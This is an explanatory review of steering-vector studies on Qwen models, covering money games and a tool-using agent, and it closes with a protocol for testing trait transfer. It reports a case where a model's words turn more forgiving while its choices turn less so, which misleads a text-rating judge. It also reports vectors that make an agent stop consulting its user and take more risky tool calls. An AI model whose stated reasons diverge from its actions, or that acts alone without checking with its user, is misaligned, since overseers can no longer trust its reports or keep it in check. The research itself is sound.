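Games with money make it easier to separate what a model writes from what it does. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Johnathan Sun and Andrew Zhang built a vector for altruism, which is one facet of agreeableness. It came from Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping coworkers. They then steered the same model at layer 20 while it played six games:

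- *Dictator*: the model has $100 and decides how much to give to a second player.
- *Ultimatum*: it proposes how to split $100, and both get nothing if the second player refuses.
- *Trust*: any money it sends is worth three times as much to the second player, who decides how much to return.
- *Apology*: it has cost the second player $100 and decides how much to pay back.
- *Overfishing*: both players take fish from one lake, and the stock collapses if they take more than 100.
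- *Prisoner's dilemma*: both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate.

In the dictator game, steering with the vector raised the model's average gift from $15 without steering to $55 at a strength of 3. The model's reasons also changed. The word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per reply at a strength of −3 and almost never at 3, where "kind" appeared about once per reply. The dilemmas that produced the vector contained no such games, so this is much further transfer than rewording would show.

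The dictator game is also the clearest measure of altruism among the six games. In the trust game, a player may send money out of generosity or because they expect to get more back. Sun and Zhang found that these two motives can be separated in the model too. A separate vector, built from optimistic and pessimistic statements about other people, had a larger effect than the altruism vector on the model's predictions of what the second player would give.

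Steering away from altruism worked less well. Gifts fell slightly as the strength was lowered to −2, but below that the model's offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction. Alternatively, any strong disturbance may push the model towards a conventional answer, such as an even split, which could also explain part of the rise to $55. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help to settle this, but Sun and Zhang report no such comparison.

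In some games, the model's words changed more than its choices. In the apology game, the judge's altruism rating tripled between strengths of 0 and 5, while the payment rose by only half.

A vector for forgiveness produced a more serious mismatch. Sun and Zhang tested it in eight scenarios, most of which involved a player who had behaved badly before. As the steering strength rose, the judge rated the replies as more forgiving in all eight. Yet the model's choices became less forgiving in the trust scenarios, in a game about punishing a cheat and in one about choosing a partner. After a betrayal in the trust game, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, it was more inclined to sympathise with the other player and consider the possible gains.

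Han and colleagues found that a persona prompt can change how a model describes itself without changing its behaviour. Here the behaviour changed in the opposite direction to the one intended, but a researcher relying on the judge's ratings would have concluded that the induction had worked.

### Five traits in an agent

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Jia Qing Yap steered an agent (a model that can act by calling tools) built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The agent could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Yap built vectors for five traits (autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference) and ran 50 tasks under each of 36 conditions.

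The measures were counts of logged tool calls, so persuasive wording couldn't affect them. Without steering, 78% of the agent's tool calls were questions to the user. Steering with the autonomy vector at a strength of 2 reduced the agent's questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and increased its other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10.

Yap then measured each vector's effect on the other traits. The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the steered and unsteered averages divided by the standard deviation. An effect of 0.8 or more usually counts as large.

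| Vector | Never asks the user (autonomy) | Other tool calls (eagerness) | Number of turns (persistence) | Share of risky calls (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Eagerness | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

All five vectors raised autonomy, including the one for deference, which should have lowered it. The persistence vector made the agent give up sooner. Yap concludes that the vectors mostly act on a single axis of agency, which runs from checking with the user to acting alone. The vectors were nearly orthogonal to each other. This means little for most pairs, because their vectors came from different layers, but the eagerness and risk vectors came from the same layer.

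However, the autonomy measure counts a run as autonomous if the agent never asks the user anything, even if the agent does nothing. At a strength of 5, the autonomy vector stopped all tool calls in every task, which counts as perfect autonomy by this measure. With the risk vector, 70% of runs had no tool calls, compared with 38% before steering. The scores of 1.29 for persistence and risk may therefore be due in large part to inactivity.

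The count of other tool calls doesn't have this problem. It rose clearly under the autonomy, eagerness and deference vectors but not under the persistence or risk vectors, so the evidence for a shared axis is good for the first three and doubtful for the other two. Those three vectors also produced different kinds of action. Under the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, whereas under the eagerness vector, at a strength of 3, 88% were web searches.

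All 35 steered conditions used one of the five trait vectors, so it is unclear how much an arbitrary disturbance of the same size would have changed how often the agent asked. None of the five traits is one of the Big Five.

The effect depended heavily on which tokens Yap steered. When Yap added the autonomy vector only while the agent was writing, other tool calls stayed at about 0.3 per task. Adding it only while the model processed the prompt raised them to 1.16. Blas and colleagues steered only during the reply and got strong effects on personality, but a researcher who used their settings on this agent would have concluded that the trait doesn't transfer to actions. The difference may come from this model's unusual design, in which most layers pass along a running summary of the text, but it is still a reason to test both options before choosing one.

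### A protocol for testing transfer

These studies suggest the following procedure for a Big Five vector:

1. **Write down the predictions.** For each test, name the behaviour that should change and its direction. Name some situations in which the trait should make no difference, such as arithmetic.
2. **Divide the situations into three sets.** Use one to extract the vector, one to choose the layer, strength and tokens, and one for the final test. Divide them by topic, so that if the first set includes parties, the final set does not.
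3. **Fix the settings.** Once the final test begins, change nothing about the vector or how it is applied.
4. **Add random vectors.** Give them the same length as the trait vector and add them at the same layer and tokens. If the trait vector has a larger effect than all of 19 random vectors, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20. With 99 random vectors, it is 1 in 100.
5. **Tune the competing methods too.** A persona prompt or another kind of vector deserves as much searching on the second set as the method under test.
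6. **Move outwards one step at a time.** Test reworded items, then new situations, other tasks and tools. Use several roles, and compare steered with unsteered answers within each role.
7. **Score choices separately from words.** Record the sum of money, the option or the tool call, and have a judge who doesn't know the target trait rate the text.
8. **Measure what should not change.** Score the other four traits, the length and vocabulary of the replies, and accuracy on unrelated tasks. Report runs in which the model gives no valid answer or takes no action as a separate category.
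9. **Report the results by situation and facet.** Give the average effect, the share of situations in which the behaviour moved the right way, and the uncertainty that comes from having tested only some situations.

For extraversion, the final set might include advice to a new employee, a story about a train journey, and an office task in which the agent can either message colleagues or search the files alone. The vector should make the advice bolder and the messages more frequent. If random vectors increase the messages just as much, the extra messages are not evidence of extraversion. If the advice becomes bolder but the agent contacts nobody, the effect extends to the third step but not the fourth.
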